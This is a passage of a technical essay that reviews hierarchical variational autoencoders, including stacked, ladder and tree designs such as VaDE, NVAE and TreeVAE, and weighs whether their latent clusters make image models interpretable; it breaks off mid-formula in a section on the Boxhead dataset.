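# Whether hierarchical latent clusters make the representations of deep generative models interpretable

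## Variational autoencoders, latent clusters and what reading them would mean

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained on unlabelled examples. One network, the encoder, compresses data into a short list of numbers, and the other, the decoder, produces new data from such lists. The numbers are latent variables, unobserved quantities that the model uses to generate observed data such as the pixels of an image. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) gave the method its name and its training objective. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes uses of the method ranging from generating data to representation learning, where the goal is to obtain the latent variables themselves. Diffusion models, a later family of image generators, follow the same template. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and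 colleagues, 2025) describes them as keeping the learned decoder and replacing the learned encoder with a fixed process that adds noise.

Some variational autoencoders split their latent variables into several groups, or layers, and give each layer its own set of clusters. Two examples are VLAC (Willetts, Roberts and Holmes, 2019, *Disentangling to Cluster*) and MFCVAE (Falck, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders*). One layer may sort images by the digit they show and another by colour or style. These models are appealing because a person could then read them, using an image's cluster at each layer to tell what the model has recorded about it.

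### Encoder, decoder and objective

A variational autoencoder models data, such as images, as the result of two random draws. The first draws a latent vector $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. The second draws an image $x$ from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ that depends on $z$. A neural network with weights $\theta$, called the decoder, computes this second distribution. For a black-and-white image, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the latent variables are independent and each has mean zero and variance one.

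Inferring which values of $z$ could have produced a given image is harder than generating an image from $z$. It requires an integral over every possible $z$, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder, to approximate the answer. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every latent variable. These define a Gaussian distribution over codes, $q_\phi(z|x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights. Training samples a code from this distribution by computing $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. This keeps $z$ a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so gradient methods can adjust both networks at once.

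The quantity that training maximises is the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over codes drawn from the encoder's cloud. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns the original image a high probability given its code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z) - \log p(z)]$, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the "evidence" $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the whole model. The gap between the two quantities is the KL divergence between the encoder's cloud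 and the exact distribution of codes that it approximates.

With a Gaussian cloud and a standard Gaussian prior, each latent variable adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$ to the KL penalty. A variable with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the penalty but gives the decoder no information. A variable with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ adds about 3.8 nats (units of information under natural logarithms), so it is worth having only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that. The formula has no term for the categories that people use, and the latent variables end up encoding whatever improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Recording a background colour helps to predict nearly every pixel of an image, while recording the short strokes that separate a 3 from an 8 helps with only a few.

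### Clusters in the prior

A standard Gaussian has one peak, so it gives the codes no reason to fall into groups. Dilokthanakul, Mediano and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, and Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Deep Embedding*, both replaced it with a mixture of Gaussians. In the version of Jiang and colleagues, known as VaDE, the prior is

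$$p(z) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I)$$

where $K$ is a number of components that the researcher fixes in advance, $\pi_c$ is the share of the data that component $c$ accounts for, and $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I)$ is a Gaussian with centre $\mu_c$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$, without correlations between the latent variables ($I$ is the identity matrix). Each component counts as one cluster. To generate an image, the model picks a component, draws $z$ from it and decodes. Training adjusts the shares, centres and variances together with the two networks.

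Sorting an existing image into a cluster takes the encoder and Bayes' rule:

$$p(c|z) = \frac{\pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I)}{\sum_{c'=1}^{K} \pi_{c'}\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_{c'}, \sigma_{c'}^2 I)}$$

With one latent variable and two equally common components of variance one, centred at $-2$ and $2$, a code of $0.5$ belongs to the component at $2$ with probability 0.88, and a code of $0$ is equally likely to belong to either. Jiang and colleagues argued that assigning clusters by this probability, $p(c|z)$, makes one term of the objective vanish. Falck and colleagues later corrected the derivation, showing that the term's minimum is generally above zero. The best assignment comes from averaging $\log p(c|z)$ over the encoder's distribution of codes, exponentiating, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. With one sampled code per image, the two calculations give the same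 result, so VaDE's experimental results stand.

Learning the clusters during training matters. Jiang and colleagues also fitted mixtures after training, to the codes of a plain autoencoder and to those of a variational autoencoder with the usual prior. Both approaches sorted handwritten digits clearly worse than VaDE did.

GMVAE, the model of Dilokthanakul and colleagues, has an extra latent vector $w$ with an ordinary Gaussian prior. A network turns $w$ into the centres and variances of the $K$ components, and the rest works as in VaDE. They trained the model with ten components and no labels, then held $w$ at zero and drew ten images from each component. Each component produced a different digit, and all ten images from it showed that digit. When they varied $w$ and kept the component fixed, the handwriting changed but the digit stayed the same. These clusters are about as readable as clusters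 get, and the result suggests that the two sets of latent variables capture different features of the image.

Some training runs turn out worse. In one ten-component configuration, GMVAE's best run matched 88.5% of test digits to their true class, and its average run matched 82.3%. VaDE's published figure of 94.5% is the best of ten restarts, while Falck and colleagues got an average of 89.1% when they trained it themselves. Clusters can also merge, because GMVAE's objective penalizes confident cluster assignments and the model can reduce that penalty by making its components overlap. On artificial data made of five arcs, all the components merged and every point belonged equally to each of them. Dilokthanakul and colleagues avoided this by holding the penalty constant until it passed a threshold, which gave the components time to spread out. The problem did not arise on handwritten digits.

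### Four datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. One of them, MNIST, holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Falck and colleagues name digit class, stroke width and slant as its most prominent characteristics, but only digit class is labelled.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of digits cropped from Google Street View. The images vary in the digit, its style, the background, the resolution and the number of neighbouring digits, but the label gives only the central digit. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra images.

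3DShapes is artificial, so it is the only one of the four datasets for which all the factors that generated the images are known. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) lists six factors: floor colour, wall colour and object colour with ten values each, scale with eight, shape with four and orientation with fifteen. Every combination occurs exactly once, for a total of 480,000 images.

CelebA contains 202,599 face images of 10,177 celebrities, according to MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. The images vary widely in pose and background, and each is labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as Male or Wearing Earrings. The labels come from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). For many attributes, one answer is much more common than the other. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) reports that always guessing the more common answer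 for Narrow Eyes and Double Chin beat the previous best trained system, so a high score on such an attribute may mean very little.

### One partition or several

Suppose a set of images varies in two ways, with ten digits and five colours. A single set of clusters that captures both needs one cluster for each combination, or $10 \times 5 = 50$ clusters. Separate sets for digits and colours need $10 + 5 = 15$ in total. The gap grows quickly with more attributes, because the joint count is the product of the numbers of values and the separate count is their sum. For the six factors of 3DShapes, the sum is 57 and the product is 480,000. The dataset has one image for each combination, so a joint clustering would put every image in its own cluster. The 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA would need 80 clusters in separate sets, or about 1.1 trillion in a joint set.

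This is the main argument that Willetts et al. and Falck et al. give for clustering in several layers. It is somewhat weaker for real data. Falck et al. note that some combinations may never occur (MNIST might contain no right-tilted zeros), and that a layer can perform better with more components than its attribute has values. Separate sets also require an assumption that a joint set doesn't need. The layers are independent in MFCVAE's prior, so every combination of components has some probability, including any missing from the data.

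I think the count matters less for reading than what a joint clustering leaves out.

If cluster 12 holds red 3s and cluster 37 holds blue 3s, the prior does not encode that they share a digit, and a reader has to inspect all fifty clusters to find the ten-by-five grid of digits and colours. A model with only ten components could use them for digits or for something else. Falck and colleagues consider digit class and style equally reasonable ways to cluster MNIST, and they hold that no single partition is correct in exploratory work. Clustering by slant would therefore not be a mistake, though it would score badly against the digit labels. Even with fifty components, the single-layer mixture model that Willetts and colleagues trained on SVHN had latent variables that entangled class, colour and style.

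### Reading a model and generating with it

A model can produce varied, convincing images even if its latent variables can't be interpreted, because generation requires only that random draws from the prior decode into something like the data. Lai and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the decoder is flexible enough to model the data without using $z$. The objective is then optimized when the encoder returns the prior for every image. Samples look right, but changing $z$ has no effect on them. This failure, in which a latent variable carries no information about the input, is called posterior collapse.

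A model can also be hard to interpret even when it works well. A model with fifty joint clusters could generate the same images in the same proportions as one with ten clusters for digits and five for colours, but only the second would have a separate part that a person could identify as colour. Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images because a decoder trained on squared error outputs the average of all the images whose codes overlap. Poor image quality need not prevent interpretation, though, since a component that always produces a blurry 7 is still easy to name.

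The claim that layered clusters make a model interpretable asks for much more than good samples. It depends on four premises:

1. Each layer controls one attribute.
2. The components in a layer correspond to values of that attribute.
3. This structure recurs when the model is retrained and is not chosen by the observer.
4. A person can use it to predict what the model does.

The link between layers and attributes would break if one layer changed digit and colour together, or if two layers both changed the digit. Even if a layer controls only one attribute, its components may fit that attribute badly. Slant varies continuously, so ten components for slant would divide it at arbitrary points. Surplus components do less harm, because if five of them all hold 7s, a reader has more names to learn but can still trust each name.

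The argument includes a premise about retraining because training starts from random weights, and the spread between GMVAE's best and average runs shows that the outcome can depend on the run. The interpretation may also depend on the observer. Someone who looks through several layers, finds one where the digit happens to vary and names it the digit layer has learned something about that one trained model. It remains open whether the method reliably produces such a layer and whether a different observer would have picked the same one.

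Prediction is the hardest of the four to satisfy, because people can name a component and feel they understand it when they don't. A person who can read the model should be able to predict, before the decoder runs, how swapping one component for another will change an unfamiliar image. Naming the rows in a grid of samples afterwards cannot test this, since whoever names them has already seen the results.

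## Three kinds of latent hierarchy: stacked layers, ladders and trees

Researchers call a variational autoencoder "hierarchical" if it has any of three structures. In a stacked hierarchy, the distribution of each layer depends on the layers above it. In a ladder hierarchy, the layers are statistically independent and differ in how much of the decoder their values pass through. In a tree, clusters split into smaller clusters, or links connect several separate clusterings. VLAC and MFCVAE, the models with a set of clusters in every layer, are ladders. Only some trees have the structure that the word "hierarchical" suggests, with general categories at the top and finer ones below.

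### Stacked layers

A stacked hierarchy with $L$ layers factorises the joint distribution of an image $x$ and its latent variables as

$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(x|z_1, \dots, z_L)\; p(z_L) \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} p(z_\ell | z_{\ell+1}, \dots, z_L)$$

Layer 1 is nearest the image and layer $L$ is the deepest. To generate an image, the model draws $z_L$ from a standard Gaussian. It then draws each lower layer from a Gaussian whose mean and variance a network computes from the layers above, and finally draws the image. In a common simpler version, called Markov, each layer depends only on the layer directly above it, and the image depends only on layer 1. Lai and colleagues describe the chain as capturing structure at progressively finer levels. They add that the same layered idea reappears in score-based methods, which include diffusion models.

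The training objective has one KL penalty for each layer. Writing $z_{>\ell}$ for all the layers above layer $\ell$, the penalty is the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\ell|x, z_{>\ell})\,\|\,p(z_\ell|z_{>\ell})\big)$$

This measures how much the image changes the distribution of layer $\ell$ once the layers above are known. According to *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023), posterior collapse occurs in layer $\ell$ exactly when $z_\ell$ and $x$ are independent given $z_{>\ell}$. A collapsed layer can still look informative. If layer 2 records the digit and layer 1 takes its mean from layer 2, someone who inspects layer 1 alone will find the digit there, although layer 1 has added nothing. The paper's remedy is to make the top layer a fixed transformation of the image, such as a smaller copy of it. A person chooses this transformation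 and training cannot change it, so a reader knows what the top layer holds.

### Why the bottom layer is enough at the optimum

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, argued that stacking gains nothing in a perfectly trained model. Their proof rewrites the objective, averaged over the data, as

$$-H(p_{\text{data}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\Big]$$

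The entropy $H(p_{\text{data}})$ is a property of the data, so training cannot affect it. Neither divergence can fall below zero, so the objective peaks when both are zero. At that point the model generates images with exactly the frequencies found in the data, and the encoder returns the exact distribution of codes for every image. Bayes' rule then gives

$$q(x|z_1) = \frac{q(z_1|x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)}{q(z_1)} = p(x|z_1)$$

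In words, the images that the encoder would map to a given $z_1$ are the images that the decoder produces from it, in the same proportions. Now take any image, encode it into layer 1, decode the result, and repeat:

$$z_1^{(t)} \sim q(z_1|x^{(t)}), \qquad x^{(t+1)} \sim p(x|z_1^{(t)})$$

This is a Gibbs chain, which samples from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time given the others. If $x^{(t)}$ follows the data distribution, so does $x^{(t+1)}$. If the chain is also ergodic, which roughly means that it can reach any image from any other and that its starting point eventually stops affecting the samples, it converges to the data distribution without using layers 2 to $L$.

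Zhao and colleagues tried this on a three-layer Markov stack trained on MNIST. Images from the bottom-layer chain looked about as good as those from the full model. They compared the images only by eye, but the result suggests that the redundancy also occurs in models that are not ideal.

Most of the proof's premises hold only at the optimum. Away from it, the model's images do not quite follow the data distribution and the encoder only approximates the true distribution of codes, so the two conditional distributions of $x$ given $z_1$ differ and the chain drifts towards a distribution other than that of the data. Ergodicity is a separate assumption, and good clusters make it harder to satisfy. If layer 1 separated 3s from 8s perfectly, a chain that started at a 3 would never produce an 8.

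The decoder in a Markov stack sees only layer 1, so layer 1 has to contain everything the decoder uses, however well or badly the stack is trained. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker result for stacks in which the image depends on every layer. In those stacks, the chain redraws all the layers together, and the only parts of the model it doesn't need are the distributions that link one layer to the next.

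The result matters more for efficiency than for interpretation. An upper layer that held only the digit class would be redundant in this sense, since layer 1 would hold the class too. But it would still help someone interpret the model, because layer 1 would mix the class with everything else. The argument also applies to a model with a single layer, where the chain never draws from the prior, and that gives little reason to think priors are useless.

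A recent experiment supports the claim about redundancy in a related kind of model. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) compared a two-level autoencoder with a single-level one on ImageNet photographs. Both models replace each code with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. They had the same number of encoder outputs per image (655,360) and the same total codebook budget. Many codebook entries went unused at first, but after Reyhanian and Wiskott reset the idle entries and tuned the size of the codebooks, the difference in reconstruction error almost disappeared. They leave open whether the extra level helps with other things, such as generating new images.

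### What Gaussian layers can represent

Zhao and colleagues' second argument bears more directly on what a person could read from the codes. At the optimum, the model and the encoder have the same joint distribution of images and codes, so they also have the same conditional distributions, including $q(z_\ell|z_{>\ell}) = p(z_\ell|z_{>\ell})$. Nearly all stacked models make the right-hand side Gaussian, so the left-hand side must be Gaussian too. Such a stack can therefore learn only hierarchies in which the distribution of each layer, given the layers above it, has a single peak.

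The hierarchies people have in mind often break this rule. Suppose an upper layer records only that an image shows a 7, and the layer below records whether the 7 has a crossbar. Given "7", the lower layer's distribution needs two peaks. A Gaussian stack can avoid this by moving the crossbar information into the upper layer, so that each upper value gives a single peak below. The model fits the data just as well, but the upper layer no longer represents only the category.

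The two distributions again match exactly only at the optimum. Before that, training only encourages them to match, as Zhao and colleagues put it. The limit also applies to each step, not to the whole stack. Child (2020) proved in *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* that, under some technical conditions, a stack of $N$ layers can approximate any distribution over $N$ latent variables. With enough layers, single-peaked steps can together produce a distribution with many peaks.

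To see what a stack learns in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained three-layer Markov models on MNIST and SVHN. They wrote each layer as

$$z_\ell = \mu_\ell(z_{\ell+1}) + \sigma_\ell(z_{\ell+1}) \odot \epsilon_\ell$$

where $\epsilon_\ell$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. They then held the noise fixed in two layers and redrew it in the third. On both datasets, new noise in layer 3 changed nearly everything about the image, while new noise in layer 1 or layer 2 made only very minor local changes. They saw no notable hierarchy of features.

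This is consistent with the Gibbs result, in which layer 1 was sufficient by itself, because the value of $z_1$ includes a mean inherited from the layers above. Layer 1 can hold the whole image while its own noise contributes almost nothing. For someone trying to interpret it, such a model is no better than one with a single layer, since almost all the variation comes from one layer.

### Stacks that use their layers

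The three-layer test used a basic stack, and other researchers have had more success in training models that use every layer. Ladder VAE is an early example. Despite its name, it is a stacked hierarchy with the same generative model as the ordinary Markov stack. *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues, 2016) changed only the encoder.

The encoder of an ordinary stack works upwards: it infers layer 1 from the image, layer 2 from layer 1, and so on. In Ladder VAE, an upward pass first computes a rough estimate for every layer, with mean $\hat\mu_\ell$ and variance $\hat\sigma_\ell^2$. A downward pass then combines each estimate with the prediction that the generative model makes from the layer above, $\mu_{p,\ell}$ and $\sigma_{p,\ell}^2$:

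$$\sigma_{q,\ell}^2 = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_\ell^{-2} + \sigma_{p,\ell}^{-2}}, \qquad \mu_{q,\ell} = \frac{\hat\mu_\ell\,\hat\sigma_\ell^{-2} + \mu_{p,\ell}\,\sigma_{p,\ell}^{-2}}{\hat\sigma_\ell^{-2} + \sigma_{p,\ell}^{-2}}$$

The estimate with the lower variance gets more weight. If the layer above gives an estimate of 0 with variance 1 and the image gives an estimate of 2 with variance 0.25, the weights are 1 and 4, and the combined estimate is 1.6 with variance 0.2.

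Sønderby and colleagues trained five-layer models on MNIST, with 64 latent variables in layer 1 and only 4 in layer 5. In the ordinary stack, every layer above layer 2 collapsed. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and a warm-up period, in which the KL penalty grows gradually from zero, each brought one more layer into use. The Ladder VAE, trained with both, used all five layers. In plots of its codes, the points grouped by digit more clearly in higher layers, and most clearly in layer 5, even though the model had no mixture prior to encourage clusters.

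The ordinary five-layer stack left its upper layers unused, while the three-layer stack tested by Zhao and colleagues left its lower layers nearly unused. The networks and measurements differed, but in both cases the generative model allowed a division of labour between layers that training did not produce. Zhao and colleagues argue that Ladder VAE has the same limits as other stacks because its generative model is the standard one. They are right about the two proofs, but the plots show that the encoder affects which solution training finds. This weakens the case that stacks cannot learn structured features in practice.

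Vahdat and Kautz (2020), in *NVAE*, took stacking much further, with up to 36 groups of latent variables arranged as maps that grow from $8 \times 8$ at the top to $128 \times 128$ near the image. To stop groups from collapsing, they put a lighter KL penalty on groups that carried little information and a heavier one on groups that carried a lot. They did this for about the first 25,000 training steps, then returned to the ordinary objective. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one of 30 groups ended up switched off.

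Vahdat and Kautz then examined what each scale controls in pictures of faces by fixing the latent variables at the top scales and resampling the rest. The $8 \times 8$ groups held most of the global structure of the face. The next scale could change the eyes, hair colour, skin tone and face shape, and the lower scales changed mostly fine detail. However, resampling the lowest scale alone still altered the hair colour slightly, so that attribute was spread over at least two scales, which the first premise of interpretability rules out.

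NVAE's size also makes its representation hard to interpret. With 20 channels at each position, its model for $256 \times 256$ faces has about six million latent variables, while each image has 196,608 pixel values. The top scale has 5,120 of these variables. None of the model's latent variables belongs to a named cluster, because every layer is an ordinary Gaussian given the layers above.

Child's experiments on even deeper stacks complicate the claim that extra layers are redundant. Child took a 48-layer network with 41 million parameters and trained versions in which blocks of neighbouring layers were independent of one another. This reduced the effective depth without changing the number of parameters. On small ImageNet pictures, the test loss fell from 4.30 at an effective depth of 3 to 4.06 at 12 and 3.95 at 48. Depth therefore helps a real model fit the data. This is compatible with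 the Gibbs result because none of these models is at the optimum, and a shallow stack gets less close than a deep one to the same ideal target.

In the same work, the first several low-resolution layers of a face model almost entirely determined the global features of the image, although they held less than 1% of the latent variables. This is a real coarse-to-fine hierarchy, but it sorts information by spatial scale, which people rarely do. Hair colour covers a larger area than a smile, but neither is a more general concept than the other.

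### Ladders

After criticising stacks, Zhao and colleagues proposed a model with no dependence between layers at all. They called it the variational ladder autoencoder, or VLAE. Its encoder is a single chain of networks $g_\ell$ with an exit at each depth:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = g_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\ell(h_\ell),\, \sigma_\ell^2(h_\ell)\big)$$

The signal $h_1$ has passed through one network and $h_3$ through three, so $z_3$ can depend on the image in a more complicated way than $z_1$ can. The decoder is the mirror image:

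$$\tilde z_L = f_L(z_L), \qquad \tilde z_\ell = f_\ell(\tilde z_{\ell+1}, z_\ell), \qquad x \sim r\big(x;\, f_0(\tilde z_1)\big)$$

The $f_\ell$ are neural networks, $\tilde z_\ell$ is an intermediate signal with no noise of its own, and $r$ is a Gaussian with fixed variance whose mean is the finished image. Each $f_\ell$ processes $z_\ell$ with one network, joins the result to the signal from above, and processes the combination with a second network. In a three-layer model, $z_3$ enters first and passes through every stage, while $z_1$ enters just before the end.

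The prior is a standard Gaussian over all the latent variables together:

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_L) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{N}(z_\ell;\, 0, I)$$

The prior contains no hierarchy. If every layer had the same number of latent variables, shuffling the layers would not change the prior. Only the networks distinguish one layer from another. Zhao and colleagues call this design a flat hierarchy and train it with the objective of an ordinary single-layer model.

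The design therefore needs a reason why different attributes should end up in different layers. Zhao and colleagues offer what they describe as an informal assumption that if $z_i$ is more abstract than $z_j$, then inferring $z_i$ from the image takes a more expressive network than $z_j$ does, and so does generating the image from $z_i$ with the other layers fixed. They measure expressiveness loosely, by network depth. They report that on MNIST, layer 1 came to represent stroke width, layer 2 digit width and tilt, and layer 3 mostly the digit's identity.

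The assumption limits only what the shallow layers can encode. A shallow network may be unable to compute digit class, which would keep the class out of layer 1. But a deep network can also compute simple attributes, so the assumption doesn't keep stroke width out of layer 3. For that, Zhao and colleagues rely on the limited capacity of the codes, which means the model reconstructs images better if it encodes simple attributes in the shallow layers. This tendency is plausible, but it may well depend on the networks and the data.

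Independence between layers makes a ladder easy to interpret in one respect, because a person can resample one layer without changing the distribution of the others. In a stack, changing an upper layer changes which values are likely in the lower layers. But independence is a drawback when the attributes are correlated. Zeros are usually wide and ones are narrow, and Zhao and colleagues mention that VLAE generates more zeros than ones when the layer-2 code represents a wide digit. Since the prior draws layer 3 independently of layer 2, the decoder must turn some layer-3 codes into different digits depending on the width, so those codes have no fixed meaning. A stack could represent the same correlation in $p(z_2|z_3)$ without changing what the layer-3 codes mean.

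### Trees

Unlike the previous two designs, TreeVAE directly divides categories into subcategories. Manduchi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced it in *Tree Variational Autoencoders* in 2023. Its latent variables sit at the nodes of a binary tree, and each image follows a path from the root to one of the leaves.

To generate an image, the model first draws a latent vector from a standard Gaussian at the root of the tree. A small network called a router computes the probability of going left or right from this vector. The model picks a branch at random with that probability, then draws the child's latent vector from a Gaussian that depends on the parent's. It repeats these steps until it reaches a leaf, which has its own decoder to produce the image. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the decisions on the way to it, so two decisions with probabilities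 0.9 and 0.8 lead to their leaf with probability 0.72. A matching set of routers in the encoder sorts existing images.

The tree takes shape during training. It starts as a root with two leaves. At each step, the leaf with the most images gets two children, and the new part is trained while the rest stays frozen. At the end, all the weights are trained together and empty branches are removed. Every image in a leaf also belongs to all the clusters above that leaf, so the clusters nest by construction.

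Manduchi and colleagues ran every method ten times from different random starts. With ten leaves, TreeVAE reached a mean cluster accuracy of 90.2% on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points between runs. They also clustered the codes of other models using a standard method that builds a tree by repeatedly merging similar clusters. This gave an accuracy of 86.6% for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 80.3% for the top layer of a Ladder VAE. The class structure visible in Ladder VAE's top layer did not lead to more accurate clusters than the ordinary model's codes on MNIST, but it did on the other datasets they tried. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, TreeVAE reached 63.6% and the Ladder VAE baseline 55.9%.

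The most appealing tree, learned from CIFAR-10, separates animals from vehicles at its root and puts planes and ships on a shared branch lower down. Manduchi and colleagues point out that photographs can be partitioned in many ways, for instance by colour or landscape, so they added a training term that rewards the model for treating two altered copies of the same photograph alike. The choice of alterations determines what the model learns to ignore. Even with this term, accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 19.3% for the Ladder VAE baseline with a similar term. The tree is evidence that a nested model can recover categories that people recognise, given hints about which differences matter.

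*Learning Latent Superstructures in Variational Autoencoders for Deep Multidimensional Clustering* (Li, Chen et al., 2018) presented the latent tree variational autoencoder (LTVAE). It has several discrete variables $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$, each of which is a complete clustering of the data. Each variable selects the Gaussian mixture component for its own subset of the continuous latent variables. The tree links the clusterings through tables $p(Y|Y')$, which give the probability of each cluster in one clustering given the cluster in another.

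Li and colleagues let the data choose the structure. Every five passes through the data, a search tries small changes: adding or removing a clustering, adding or removing a cluster, or moving latent variables from one clustering to another. It keeps a change if it improves the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\log P(\mathcal{D}|m, \theta^*) - \frac{d(m)}{2}\log N$$

where $m$ is the candidate structure, $\mathcal{D}$ the data, $\theta^*$ the best-fitting parameters, $d(m)$ their number and $N$ the number of examples. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. On artificial data with two hidden clusterings of two clusters each, the search found both.

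On real data, the number of clusterings LTVAE found depended on the number of continuous latent variables, which the researchers chose. With 10, it usually found a single clustering of MNIST, with an accuracy of 86.3%. With 20, it found two, one by digit and one by shape and pose. When Li and colleagues held the digit clustering fixed and resampled the other, the same digit appeared upright or tilted.

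The two clusterings overlapped a good deal. Li and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two clusterings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The pose clustering scored 0.682 against the digit clustering and 0.574 against the true digit labels, so knowing an image's pose cluster reveals a lot about its digit. Some of the overlap may come from the data, since certain poses may hardly occur for certain digits, and some may come from a failure to separate the two attributes. These two causes can't be distinguished from the scores. On STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, LTVAE found four clusterings, and Li and colleagues concede that it is hard to say precisely how they differ.

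### Nested and crossed clusters

TreeVAE represents nested categories, such as animal, dog and breed, where every poodle is a dog and every dog is an animal. LTVAE represents crossed categories, such as digit and colour, where any digit can have any colour. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that a hierarchy of general and specific clusters is still one partition of the data, coarser at the top and finer at the bottom, whereas LTVAE produces several partitions.

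The clusters in layered models such as VLAC and MFCVAE are crossed, meaning that each layer groups the whole dataset separately and the clusters of layer 1 are not subdivisions of those of layer 2. The distinction matters because layered models handle nested groupings badly and trees handle crossed groupings badly.

CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, all equally common. If one layer of a ladder held the distinction between animals and vehicles and another, independent layer held the ten classes, the model would draw "vehicle" 40% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time, so 4% of draws would be a vehicle that is a dog. In total, 48% of draws would combine a category with a class that doesn't belong to it, and the decoder would have to make an image from each. Training should therefore discourage this arrangement, so anyone who looks for general categories in one layer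 of a ladder and specific ones in the next is unlikely to find them.

A tree has the opposite problem. To sort ten digits in five colours, it needs 50 leaves, one for each combination, just as a single joint clustering needs 50 clusters. If the tree splits by colour first, each colour's branch has to separate the digits again, and nothing links the split between 3s and 8s in the red branch to the one in the blue branch. The tree could equally well split by digit first, so the choice of root would be little evidence of which attribute is more fundamental.

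Both problems are visible in TreeVAE's results on CelebA. Manduchi and colleagues grew a tree with eight leaves and listed how often various attributes occur in each. They describe the root as separating women from men, but two leaves on the male side are 46.6% and 43.7% female. Smiling occurs across the whole tree, at rates between 37% and 67% in seven leaves and 22.4% in the eighth. Blonde hair is concentrated in one leaf on the female side (66.7%) but also appears in a leaf on the male side (26.1%). Some crossed attributes are encoded in the continuous latent variables instead of the branches, which could not express them. When they drew one latent vector at the root and sent it to all eight leaves, the faces kept the same overall shape, skin colour and orientation, while hair, beards and make-up varied.

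LTVAE's links allow structures between full independence and strict nesting. Its table for MNIST gives some poses almost no probability for certain digits, so the clusterings cross, but some combinations are nearly absent. If each cluster in one clustering occurred only with its own set of clusters in another, and no two sets overlapped, the table would describe nested categories. Li and colleagues found that removing the links made the model fit the data worse, which suggests that the full independence assumed by a ladder is a simplification even for images as simple as digits.

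### Boxhead, a test with a known hierarchy

Most of this evidence comes from datasets whose true structure is unknown. Chen, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) built *Boxhead*, a dataset whose structure is known. Each image shows a cube in a simple three-dimensional room, in the style of 3DShapes. Five factors are independent: the hues of the wall, the floor and the cube, the size of the cube and the viewing angle. The cube also has a large square on it, made of four smaller squares. A macro-level hue sets the overall colour of the large square, and four micro-level hues set the colours of the small ones.

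The hierarchy lies in how the objects' hues, measured from 0 to 1, depend on each other. In all three versions of the Boxhead dataset, each small square's hue is close to the large square's. Boxhead 1 keeps it within 0.1 and also makes the large square's hue depend on the cube's. Boxhead 2 and Boxhead 3 leave the large square's hue free and draw each small square's hue from a Gaussian centered on it, with a spread of 0.1 in Boxhead 2 and 0.2 in Boxhead 3. This is a relation of parts to a whole, rather than one between nested categories or independent attributes.

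Chen and colleagues compared four types of model, each with 12 latent variables. β-VAE and β-TCVAE had a single layer. β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a number β, while β-TCVAE applies β only to the part of the penalty that measures dependence between latent variables. Pro-VLAE and pro-LVAE had three layers of four variables. Pro-VLAE is a ladder that introduces its layers one at a time during training, starting from the top, and pro-LVAE is their own version of Ladder VAE with the same schedule. They trained 480 models in total, covering every combination of model type, two network sizes, four values of β, five random starts and three versions of the dataset.

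Their score, called DCI disentanglement, works as follows. A set of decision trees learns to predict each factor from the latent variables, and the trees reveal how important latent variable $i$ is for factor $j$. Dividing these importances by their sum gives proportions $P_{ij}$, and the score is

$$\sum_i \rho_i \big(1 - H(P_i)\big)$$

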